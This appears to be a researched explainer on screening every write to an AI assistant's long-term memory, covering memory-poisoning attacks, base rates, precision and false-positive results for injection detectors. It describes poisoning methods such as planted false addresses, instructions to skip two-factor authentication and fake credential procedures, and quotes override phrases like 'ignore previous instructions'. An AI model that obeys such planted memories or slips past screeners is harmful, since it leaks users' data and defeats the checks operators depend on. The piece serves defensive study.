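# False Positives, Base Rates and Latency in Screening Every Write to an AI Assistant's Memory

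## What does it mean to screen every memory write?

Many AI assistants keep a long-term memory, a store of facts, preferences and working notes that lasts beyond a single conversation. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy in March, the assistant can leave peanuts out of a recipe in June without a reminder. Storing an entry is called a memory write. Most entries are harmless, but some come from material that strangers control, such as incoming emails and web pages. An attacker can use that material to make the assistant store an entry that later causes it to act or answer as the attacker wants. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

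Screening every memory write means checking each proposed entry before the assistant stores it. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of what memory defences cost when nobody is attacking, sorts defences by the stage at which they act. Write-time defences act before storage, read-time defences filter or weigh retrieved memories without changing the store, and act-time defences check a memory just before it affects a decision. Screening every write is the most thorough write-time defence. Its value depends heavily on how often the check errs, because almost every entry it examines is harmless.

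### One entry, from inbox to action

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack on office assistants through their memory. An attacker emails the user and claims that a colleague has a new email address. The assistant, which monitors the inbox, turns the message into a memory. Depending on the assistant's design, that memory may be a summary, a few extracted facts, a record of useful steps or the exact text. The assistant tags the memory, links it to related ones and stores it. When the user later asks the assistant to write to the colleague, perhaps after several weeks, it looks up the address and sends the email to the attacker.

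A memory write can start from a chat message, a web page or the output of a tool (a program that the assistant calls, such as a calendar). Screening happens after the assistant has produced a candidate entry, which is text proposed for storage but not yet stored. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system with three parts: a store *S*, a write function *W* that turns the text currently in front of the model into an update of the store, and a retrieval function *R* that returns some of the stored entries in response to a query. A screener sits between *W* and *S*, and can be a set of rules, a trained classifier or a language model acting as a judge. Dash and colleagues report that agents typically have no screener there, so the system stores whatever the model decides to write without verifying it.

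### Why a poisoned entry lasts

Memory poisoning is closely related to prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an AI model reads, so that the model obeys them instead of its user. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit) gives an example in its guide *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*. A user asks for a summary of the day's email, and one message contains instructions that lead the assistant to send private data to an outsider. The leak can't be undone, but the attack usually ends with the session. To repeat it, the attacker has to get the model to read the instructions again.

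Poisoning removes that need. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a web page contains a line telling the assistant to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the second check at login. The assistant saves this as a preference, and every later session skips the check, even if the user never opens the page again. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says the attack "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards". The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that defences that inspect only the current prompt cannot undo a write that has already gone through.

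Some poisoned entries contain no instruction. Dash and colleagues also describe a network administration document which states that re-entering one's credentials at a certain web address is standard procedure for staying on the WiFi. The assistant stores this as office policy. Here, "false-fact poisoning" means a plainly worded false statement with no command in it, and the colleague's "new address" is another example. Such entries are hard to screen because the only thing wrong with the text is that it is untrue.

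Torres and colleagues tested attacks on five agents across four language models. On average, about 98% of the attacks got into memory and about 60% activated, meaning that the agent retrieved the poisoned memory and it altered the agent's behaviour. Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. The attack reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Of the entries that got in, 17% influenced a later session on OpenClaw and 65% did on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and about 43% on HERMES.

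The gap exists largely because HERMES stores things more freely and loads its memory into every new session automatically, while OpenClaw reads memory only when it calls a search tool. These rates come from laboratory tests, though. Dash and colleagues used a single underlying model, and in some settings they gave the malicious text to the agent directly, without the tool call that would deliver it in practice.

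Commercial products have had the same weakness. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes how Cisco researchers planted lasting instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A developer copied a software project, let the assistant help and approved the installation of a missing package. The malicious content then reached the assistant's persistent memory and could shape its behaviour in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every session.

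### From score to flag to action

A screener usually produces a score for each candidate entry, say between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning more suspicious. The operator then sets a threshold, and the screener flags every entry that scores above it. Suppose the entry about the colleague's address scores 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 lets it into memory and a threshold of 0.6 stops it. The lower threshold also stops every harmless entry that happens to score between 0.6 and 0.8, and a genuine change of address may well be among them. (A simple rule, such as a search for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", gives only a yes or a no and leaves nothing to adjust.)

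A flag by itself settles only that the entry needs different treatment. The system can then do one of several things:

- Reject the entry. The assistant discards it, possibly without telling the user.
- Quarantine it, which means holding it out of use until something or someone decides.
- Ask the user: "Should I remember that Dana's address has changed?" This needs a user who is present, and Microsoft, in its account of memory security in Microsoft 365 Copilot, notes that memory events usually happen asynchronously, apart from the conversation itself.
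- Store it with lower trust. The entry stays available, but the assistant gives it less weight, or may not act on it in sensitive matters.
- Remove the suspicious part and store the rest.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source screener whose configuration file lets operators assign each kind of finding to one of four actions: allow, redact, quarantine or block. The choice matters most when a flag is wrong, because a blocked entry is lost, but a quarantined one can be restored.

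### Counting right and wrong flags

Every screened entry is either malicious or harmless, and the screener either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 candidate entries, 10 of them malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Harmless | 32 (false positives) | 958 (true negatives) | 990 |
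| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all candidate entries that are malicious: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of malicious entries that the screener flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless entries that the screener flags: 32 of 990, or about 3.2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged entries that are malicious: 8 of 40, or 20%.

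The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, since both involve the 32 false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of harmless entries that are flagged, here about one in 31. Precision is the share of flagged entries that are real attacks. A reviewer would find 8 attacks among the 40 entries in the quarantine, so four flags in five are mistaken. Precision also depends on the base rate, and it falls further as attacks become rarer.

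Accuracy, the share of all entries the screener judges correctly, is of little use here. The screener in the table judges 966 of 1,000 entries correctly, but one that never flagged anything would judge 990 correctly and stop no attacks.

A screener's operating point consists of its recall and its false positive rate. Changing the threshold changes both, so recall alone is not very informative. For example, a screener that flags every write has a recall of 100%.

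### Why check every write?

The argument for screening every write is that an attacker can choose the route and needs only one write to succeed. Dash and colleagues count four ways text gets into an agent's long-term memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, apply a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant, condense a long conversation into notes when it outgrows the space available to the model, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. A screener that checks only explicit "remember this" requests misses the other three. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise advises developers to apply the same validation to every path into the system, not just the public entry point.

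The attacker also doesn't need any contact with the assistant. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an attack that works through a web page the agent happens to visit, and concludes that attackers can use anything an agent observes if it influences what the agent stores.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives a good reason to screen even the notes that an assistant writes for itself. When an agent reads an untrusted web page and saves the content in its own words, the result looks like one of its ordinary notes, with no sign that the content came from outside. Exempting self-written notes would let it through. A screener that reads only the wording may also miss it, so it helps to include a record of where the entry came from.

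OWASP recommends screening every memory write. In December 2025 it released a list of the ten main risks in AI systems that take actions, including memory and context poisoning (ASI06). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list and gives an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as an example of ASI06. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, the software developer Velida quotes the entry's guideline on content: "Scan all new memory writes and model outputs (rules + AI)". The scan should check for malicious or sensitive material before anything is stored. Velida checked a hobby project, a health-tracking assistant, against this guideline and found that it saved every message unscanned.

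OWASP's threat guide recommends more than automated scanning of candidate entries. It also recommends that developers record the source of each memory update, have other agents or outside checks validate changes that will persist across sessions, and compare new knowledge with trusted sources before storing it. Finally, it recommends snapshots, so that an operator can return the memory to an earlier state. Snapshots are a sensible precaution because a check that judges entries one at a time could pass every step of an attack like the one in one of the guide's scenarios, where an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel assistant until it treats charter flights as free.

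The guide's playbook on memory poisoning does not specify an acceptable false positive rate or a time limit for each check, although screening every write has three drawbacks. First, the screener wrongly flags some harmless entries. These errors are easy to overlook because, as *Utility Under Attack* (2026) observes, a system's attack success rate does not count them. Second, each check takes time, and when the screener is a language model on another server, it also adds a trip across the network. Third, the operator pays for the computation behind every check, and nearly all checks examine entries that no attacker has touched.

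## Why are most flagged memories harmless when attacks are rare?

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million memory writes a day, 100 of them malicious, and its screener has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The screener catches 90 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless entries, or about 100,000 of them. Only about one in 1,100 flagged entries is an attack, a precision of 0.09%, even though the screener classifies 99% of all entries correctly.

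The numbers are invented, but any screener runs into the same problem if its targets are rare enough.

### From base rate to precision

Write *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Of *N* candidate entries, *pN* are malicious, and the screener flags a share *r* of those, which gives *prN* true flags. The other (1 − *p*)*N* entries are harmless, and the screener flags a share *f* of them, which gives (1 − *p*)*fN* false flags. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels:

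precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, which here is the screener's flag on the entry. Because *N* cancels, a busier assistant has the same precision but more false flags to handle.

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the ratio of malicious entries to harmless ones. Dividing true flags by false flags gives *pr* / ((1 − *p*)*f*), which splits into two factors:

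odds after a flag = odds before × recall / false positive rate

In the example, the odds that a write is an attack are 100 to 9,999,900 before screening, or about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies these odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. This raises them to about 90 to 100,000, or 1 to 1,111. The flag is real evidence of an attack, but attacks are so rare that a flagged write is still very likely harmless.

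Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises the ratio to 900. The screener then produces about 10,000 false flags a day alongside the same 90 true ones, so its precision is 0.9%. For half the flags to be true, the ratio has to be about 100,000, which means a false positive rate of about 9 in a million. For nine in ten to be true, the false positive rate has to be about 1 in a million.

Better recall hardly helps precision. If the screener caught all 100 attacks and still flagged 1% of harmless entries, its precision would rise only from 0.09% to 0.10%. (The extra ten catches would matter a good deal to the people they protected.)

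The table shows precision for a recall of 90% at several base rates.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 (the example) | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in a million | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

If attacks become a hundred times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall about a hundredfold to keep precision the same. At a base rate of 1 in 100, a screener with a false positive rate of 0.1% quarantines mostly attacks. At 1 in a million, more than 99.9% of its flags are false. This problem is hard to see in test results because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. On a test set that is half malicious, even a screener with a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 99%.

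Tests of published detectors also show precision falling as attacks become rarer. None of these detectors was built for memory writes, but the same arithmetic applies. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, calculates the precision of a detector based on the language model DeBERTa-v3 for different mixes of harmless and malicious text. Precision is 89% when one text in 10 is an injection, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. All three figures imply a ratio of recall to false positive rate of about 75. With that ratio, precision would be about 0.075% at the example's attack rate of 1 in 100,000.

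A detector can score well on AUROC, a popular summary measure, and still have a low ratio. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases are attacks, the detector raises 12 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% are attacks, its precision is 0.4%. These figures imply a ratio of only about 4.

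The ratio can even fall to 1, at which point a flag carries no information. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing detector, DataSentinel, on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden injections. Its recall was 87%, but it flagged nearly every résumé, so its precision was 0.9%, slightly below the 1% that picking résumés at random would achieve.

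### The same problem in intrusion detection

Security researchers had already met this problem in software that watches computer networks for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies Bayes' rule to such software. It starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

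Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations that logs a million audit records a day. It has two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive. If the detector catches every intrusive record, about two thirds of its alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are real at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Catching only 70% of intrusive records has a smaller effect, reducing the share of real alarms at the lower rate from two thirds to 58%. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and doubts that real systems can get it as low as 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

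Axelsson worried that a security officer who finds nearly every alarm to be false will soon ignore all of them, even if there are few enough to investigate. A memory screener can block or quarantine an entry by itself, so often no person reviews its alarms. This avoids alarm fatigue, but it also means that nobody notices the screener's mistakes.

The paper also predicted that the problem would get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would not increase as quickly. Something similar could happen as assistants write more notes for themselves. Researchers have also applied the argument to other rare targets. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, studied attempts to detect hidden manipulation in text written by language models, and found that detectors either overwhelm auditors with false positives or miss the rare cases that matter.

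Axelsson called the paper's own base rate subjective and asked for measurements to replace it. For memory writes, that work has barely begun.

### How rare are planted memories?

There is no public estimate of the share of memory writes that are malicious. The available counts are of related things, such as links, web pages and résumés.

The closest thing to a field count of memory poisoning is a study Microsoft published in February 2026 on "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses,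 and Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools that add such buttons to a website.

The study shows that people outside laboratories are trying to plant memories. It can't show how often, because it counts distinct prompts, not uses. A prompt behind a button might never be clicked, or might reach thousands of assistants. Microsoft doesn't report how many clicks occurred, how many entries were stored, or the total number of writes to compare them with. It does say that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

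The base rate depends heavily on the missing numbers. An assistant with 10 million writes a day handles 600 million in 60 days. If each of the 50 prompts had led to a single write on that assistant, the base rate would be 1 in 12 million. If each had led to 10,000 writes, it would be 1 in 1,200.

The study also covers only part of the problem. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "cite". Such a search would miss a plain false statement in a document, like the WiFi instructions that look like office policy. It would also match some harmless links, such as one that asks for a summary and adds "cite your sources". The base rate also depends partly on whether promotional memories count as attacks. An operator who wanted to stop only theft and sabotage would put it lower.

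### Injections on web pages

Researchers have measured prompt injection on the web more thoroughly. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches using grouping and manual review, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

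That is close to the example's 10 malicious writes per million only by coincidence. Assistants don't visit web pages at random, and most pages they read never lead to a memory. The injections were also on only 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample, so an assistant's exposure depends heavily on whether it visits one of them. Many of the injections weren't aimed at assistants' users. Some site owners wanted to stop AI companies from copying their content, and others wanted to catch bots filling in forms. However, a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and false facts, so the true number of pages with hostile content could be higher.

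The search also gives a practical example of the base-rate problem. Of 27,860 phrase matches in the archive, only 12,075 were injections. Most of the other matches came from sources such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

In April 2026, Google described a scan of Common Crawl in which a simple search also returned mostly harmless text, much of it written to teach people about injection. Google passed the matches to its Gemini model and then to human reviewers. It found pranks, search-engine tricks and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute rate, but a very low rate would still be very low after a 32% rise.

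### Injections in production traffic

Attacks are much more common where an attacker has something definite to gain. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for hidden text meant to influence automated screening. That is more than a thousand times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages. Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden lists of skills or invented experience rather than instructions, which makes these cases fairly similar to false-fact poisoning.

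The 1% figure is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues hand-checked samples and estimated that 86% of their main detector's flags were right, which would lower the figure to about 0.9%. To look for missed cases, they checked 100 résumés that two detectors had both passed, and found no hidden text. But finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be three times as many cases as the detector had found. Ruling out a small rate of missed cases takes a much larger sample.

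Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, is an extreme case. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) used a word list to score 39,026 posts for language that tells the reader to do something, and found it in 18.4%. The study didn't classify these posts as malicious, and most may be ordinary advice between agents. A screener that reacts to commands could therefore wrongly flag many notes taken from such a site.

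### How many writes does an assistant make?

Calculating a base rate also requires the total number of writes, which vendors don't publish. Two studies investigated it by asking people to donate their ChatGPT histories.

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found 7,051 memory entries belonging to 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, or about 9 each over their whole history with ChatGPT up to February 2026. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, or about 32 each. The second study's participants were heavier users because it required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. In both studies, the assistant saved about 95% or more of the entries without an explicit request from the user.

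These counts make 10 million writes a day plausible for a very large service. If users built up 9 to 32 entries in a year, 10 million writes a day would mean about 110 million to 400 million users. This is only a rough estimate, because neither study reports how long an average history was. The counts may also be too low for newer systems. Both studies looked at individual saved memories, but OpenAI has since introduced a background process it calls "dreaming", which goes through many conversations and updates what ChatGPT remembers. Agents that keep working notes on their tasks could also write far more often than a chatbot that occasionally stores a preference.

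Neither study looked for poisoned entries, and samples of this size would be of little use for estimating their base rate. The two collections hold 9,101 entries in total. If 1 write in 100,000 were malicious, the expected number of attacks among them would be about 0.09, so even a careful search would probably find none. A million entries would contain only about ten. In practice, only the companies that run large assistants have enough data to measure the base rate, and they would still need a reliable way to recognise attacks that their own screeners miss.

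### Why one base rate misleads

Even a correct average base rate would be a poor guide, because the rate depends heavily on where an entry comes from. In *PromptShield*, a benchmark for injection detectors, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) distinguish ordinary chat from data that an application passes to a model. They treat chat as practically free of injections because users are unlikely to attack themselves; the danger lies in data from third parties.

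Suppose that, of the example's 10 million writes, 9.5 million come from users' own messages and include 10 of the attacks. The other 500,000 come from emails, web pages and documents and include 90. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the results look like this:

| Origin of the entry | Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own messages | 1 in 950,000 | 9 | about 9,500 | 0.09% |
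| Outside content | about 1 in 5,600 | 81 | about 500 | 14% |
| All writes | 1 in 100,000 | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

A flag on an entry from outside content deserves attention, but a flag on something the user said is almost certainly wrong. The overall precision of 0.9% is therefore misleading for both groups.

The two groups are harder to separate than they look in the table. The buttons in Microsoft's study entered the attacker's words into the assistant as though the user had typed them, so an operator who trusted everything in the chat box would let them through. A base rate by source is not very useful unless the system knows who wrote the text.

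The false positive rate also varies between sources. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flags 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. Suppose 2% of cases are attacks and the detector catches 80% of them, the recall its threshold is meant to deliver. Its precision is then about 12% if all the harmless cases are ordinary and about 4% if they are all hard negatives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* concludes that the mix of harmless cases matters as much as how common attacks are. A memory screener tested on food preferences and birthdays may therefore do much worse on a security engineer's notes.

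Base rates also change over time. In the longer-running of the two résumé collections, the share with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The base rate of memory attacks could change much faster, since anyone with a working prompt can copy it to many pages or email it to many people. If a campaign raised the example's 100 malicious writes to 10,000 for one day, the precision of a screener with a 0.1% false positive rate would rise from 0.9% to 47% without any change to the screener. The number of missed attacks would also rise, from 10 to 1,000.

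That last figure assumes recall stays at 90% during a campaign, which is doubtful. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed, so most attacks were near copies of one another. A screener will probably catch nearly every copy of a template or miss nearly all of them, depending on whether it detects that template, so recall on any given day might be close to 100% or close to zero.

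Finally, attackers can try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, therefore reports success on the first attempt separately from success on any attempt, including revised ones. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the screener, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within seven tries and about a 90% chance within 22. Real attempts aren't independent. Resending the same text will usually get the same score, but an attacker who can test wordings on a copy of the screener may need only a few tries.

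Because attackers can retry, the base rate also doesn't determine how many people are harmed. The example's 100 malicious writes could come from 100 attackers who each try once on a different user, in which case about 10 succeed. They could also come from five attackers who each send 20 different versions to a single user. Assuming again that attempts are independent, about four of the five would get at least one entry into memory. The base rate, recall and precision are the same in both cases, but in the second, most of the targeted users end up with a poisoned memory.

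## How often do current screeners flag harmless memories?

The rate depends heavily on the kind of harmless text the screener examines. In published tests, most screeners flag 0% to 4% of ordinary text, but some of them flag 40% or more of harmless text that shares words or structure with an attack. Almost none of this evidence comes from real users' memories. The closest evidence is a benchmark of write screening, and the rest comes mainly from tests of prompt injection detectors.

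### Ten configurations on five collections of text

*Utility Under Attack*, by Arulnidhi Karunanidhi of Quantify Labs, tests ten configurations as write screeners. Three are versions of Aegis, the company's own open-source memory system. The others are a control that flags nothing, a search for fixed text patterns, three trained detectors, and two language models used as judges.

Two collections of text supply the attacks. One contains 263 direct injections, which openly tell the model to override its instructions, and the other contains 250 indirect injections, which imitate hostile content returned by a tool. Three collections are entirely harmless:

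- 750 texts from Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers
- 750 synthetic memory entries, which Karunanidhi generated from templates
- 339 sentences from NotInject, a test set of harmless sentences containing words that are common in injections

| Configuration | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | False positives, Dolly | False positives, memory entries | False positives, NotInject |
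|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple pattern search | 14.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 42.8% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 67.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
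| Aegis, rules only | 14.4% | 62.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis with GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.5% |

ProtectAI's detector and LLM Guard both use the language model DeBERTa, and their results are so similar that they probably count as one piece of evidence. With a false positive rate of 4% on memory entries, the screener in the running example would flag about 400,000 harmless entries a day. At the recall it shows on indirect injections, it would also flag about 66 attacks, so only about one flag in 6,000 would be correct.

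The language-model judges catch more attacks than the trained detectors and flag almost nothing in the two ordinary collections, even though both judges are small models from earlier generations. But with only 750 entries, the true rate behind a 0% in the table could be as high as about 0.4%, or 40,000 false flags a day in the example. The memory entries also came from templates, so they are probably tidier than what people and assistants write.

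The NotInject figures come from small counts too. The 42.8% is 145 of the 339 sentences, the 3.5% is 12 and the 1.5% is five. The gap between the DeBERTa detectors and everything else is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the rules and the best judges is only seven sentences.

Karunanidhi has a conflict of interest as the maker of Aegis, but does report some unflattering results, such as that its rules perform no better than the simple pattern search on direct injections and NotInject. The abstract gives a more favorable picture. It lists 83.2% recall on indirect injections and a 1.5% false positive rate on NotInject for the four-stage pipeline, but no configuration achieved both. Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that recall while flagging 3.5% of NotInject, and the rules-only version had the 1.5% false positive rate but caught 62% of indirect injections.

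All these recall figures concern injections. The same pipeline refused none of 360 plainly worded false statements.

### What each stage of the screener contributes

Aegis checks an entry in up to four stages and flags it if any stage does. The first stage checks length and structure. The second looks for secrets such as passwords, access keys and card numbers, and the third applies rules for detecting injections. The fourth is a language model, which normally runs only on entries that come from untrusted or unknown sources, that other agents can read, or that the rules have already marked as suspicious.

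Karunanidhi tested the stages by adding them one at a time. The first caught nothing. The secrets detector caught 155 of the 250 indirect injections, because those attacks contained strings that looked like credentials. The injection rules caught no more indirect injections, but raised recall on direct injections from 0% to 14.4%. They also caused all five of the false positives on NotInject before Claude Haiku 4.5 was added. Adding that model raised recall to 74.1% on direct and 83.2% on indirect injections, and more than doubled the false positives on NotInject.

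NotInject hardly tests the secrets detector, which looks like the best part of the system on these figures, with 62% recall on indirect injections and no false positives. The test sentences contain suspicious words, not passwords. The detector made mistakes in a different experiment, in which Karunanidhi loaded 124,462 rounds of ordinary conversation into Aegis. The system refused 109 of them, or 0.088%, as suspected credential leaks. Those rounds came from conversations about deployment configuration (the settings for running software on a server) that contained password-like strings.

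At that rate, the example's assistant would refuse about 8,800 harmless entries a day. The rate is lower than the 0.4% of harmless turns blocked in *The Price of Safety*, and the sample is by far the largest here, but some rounds appear in it more than once, so it has fewer than 124,462 distinct texts. The language-model stage would also rarely have run, because the system treated these conversations as private and trusted, so the figure mostly describes the checks that need little compute. Some of the refusals may have been useful, since a real password shouldn't be kept in memory even if no attacker put it there.

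### Other tests of memory defences

Other studies of memory defences give only indirect evidence about false positives. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a range of filters on memory writes and set the adjustable thresholds to keep 85% of harmless memories, which means a false positive rate of about 15%, or 1.5 million entries a day in the example. Even so, with most filters the assistant's accuracy barely changed when nobody was attacking it, staying around 93% to 94%. This offers only limited reassurance, because at least two of the filters admitted the harmless background records without checking them.

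*Hidden in Memory* (2026) examined a different kind of defence, instructions in the assistant's own system prompt. When users made legitimate requests to save something, the stored memory matched the request in 95.1% of 840 trials, ranging from 87.1% to 100% across models and defences. The remaining 4.9% includes any mistakes the models would have made without a defence, so it is not a false positive rate.

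*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports a run in which a filter rejected all 23 candidate entries, although the paper counts only two as blocked poison queries. Because the filter rejected everything, the run doesn't show that it can tell poisoned entries from harmless ones.

A published false positive rate may come from sessions that don't represent ordinary use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects its earlier version, which measured the rate on sessions in which an attack had failed. Its detector judges an agent's actions, not the text of memory entries. In a follow-up with ordinary sessions, the detector flagged every case in which the agent looked something up in memory and then sent an email, as an assistant might do to remind a team of a deadline.

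### Words that set off detectors

Li and Liu (2024), who introduced NotInject in *InjecGuard*, noticed that detectors were reacting to single words. One detector classified a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code as an attack, apparently because of the word "ignore".

Li and Liu built the test set from words that rank much higher in collections of injections than in ordinary text. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. The language model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, 113 sentences for each number, and the researchers checked them by hand. The sentences cover everyday questions, technical subjects and fiction, in several languages. Li and Liu warn that the set may understate the problem in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

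In Li and Liu's 2024 tests, ProtectAI's detector flagged 43% of the NotInject sentences, and Karunanidhi found almost the same rate two years later. Meta's original PromptGuard flagged 99%. Its successor, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flags only 6.5%, but part of the improvement probably comes from flagging less of everything. The original caught 97% of the attacks in Li and Liu's tests, while the successor caught 23% of the direct injections and none of the indirect ones in Karunanidhi's. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, similarly flagged one of the 339 NotInject sentences but caught only 28% of attacks.

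Newer safety models still react to trigger words, though much less. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4's from 0% to 2.7%. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none.

### Why a high F1 score did not predict false positives

Developers usually summarise a detector's quality with its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim compared this score with false positives on 1,472 harmless texts that resemble attacks. They took 872 from three public collections of instructions and conversations, selecting texts about security, system prompts, instructions and how models behave. The other 600 were written to be difficult, and include security lessons and role-play.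 Two annotators separately judged whether each text in a sample of 200 was harmless, and agreed on 199.

| Detector | F1 on the standard test | False positives, public texts | False positives, written to be difficult | False positives, all 1,472 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained for the study | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 38.3% |
| DistilBERT, trained for the study | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 47.0% |
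| Word-frequency model, trained for the study | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 40.9% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 15.2% |

Only the first three detectors were trained on the benchmark's training data, so comparisons between them and the others are approximate. Still, the detector with the best F1 score flags nearly a third of the harmless public texts, while ProtectAI's detector, which has a noticeably lower score, flags a twelfth.

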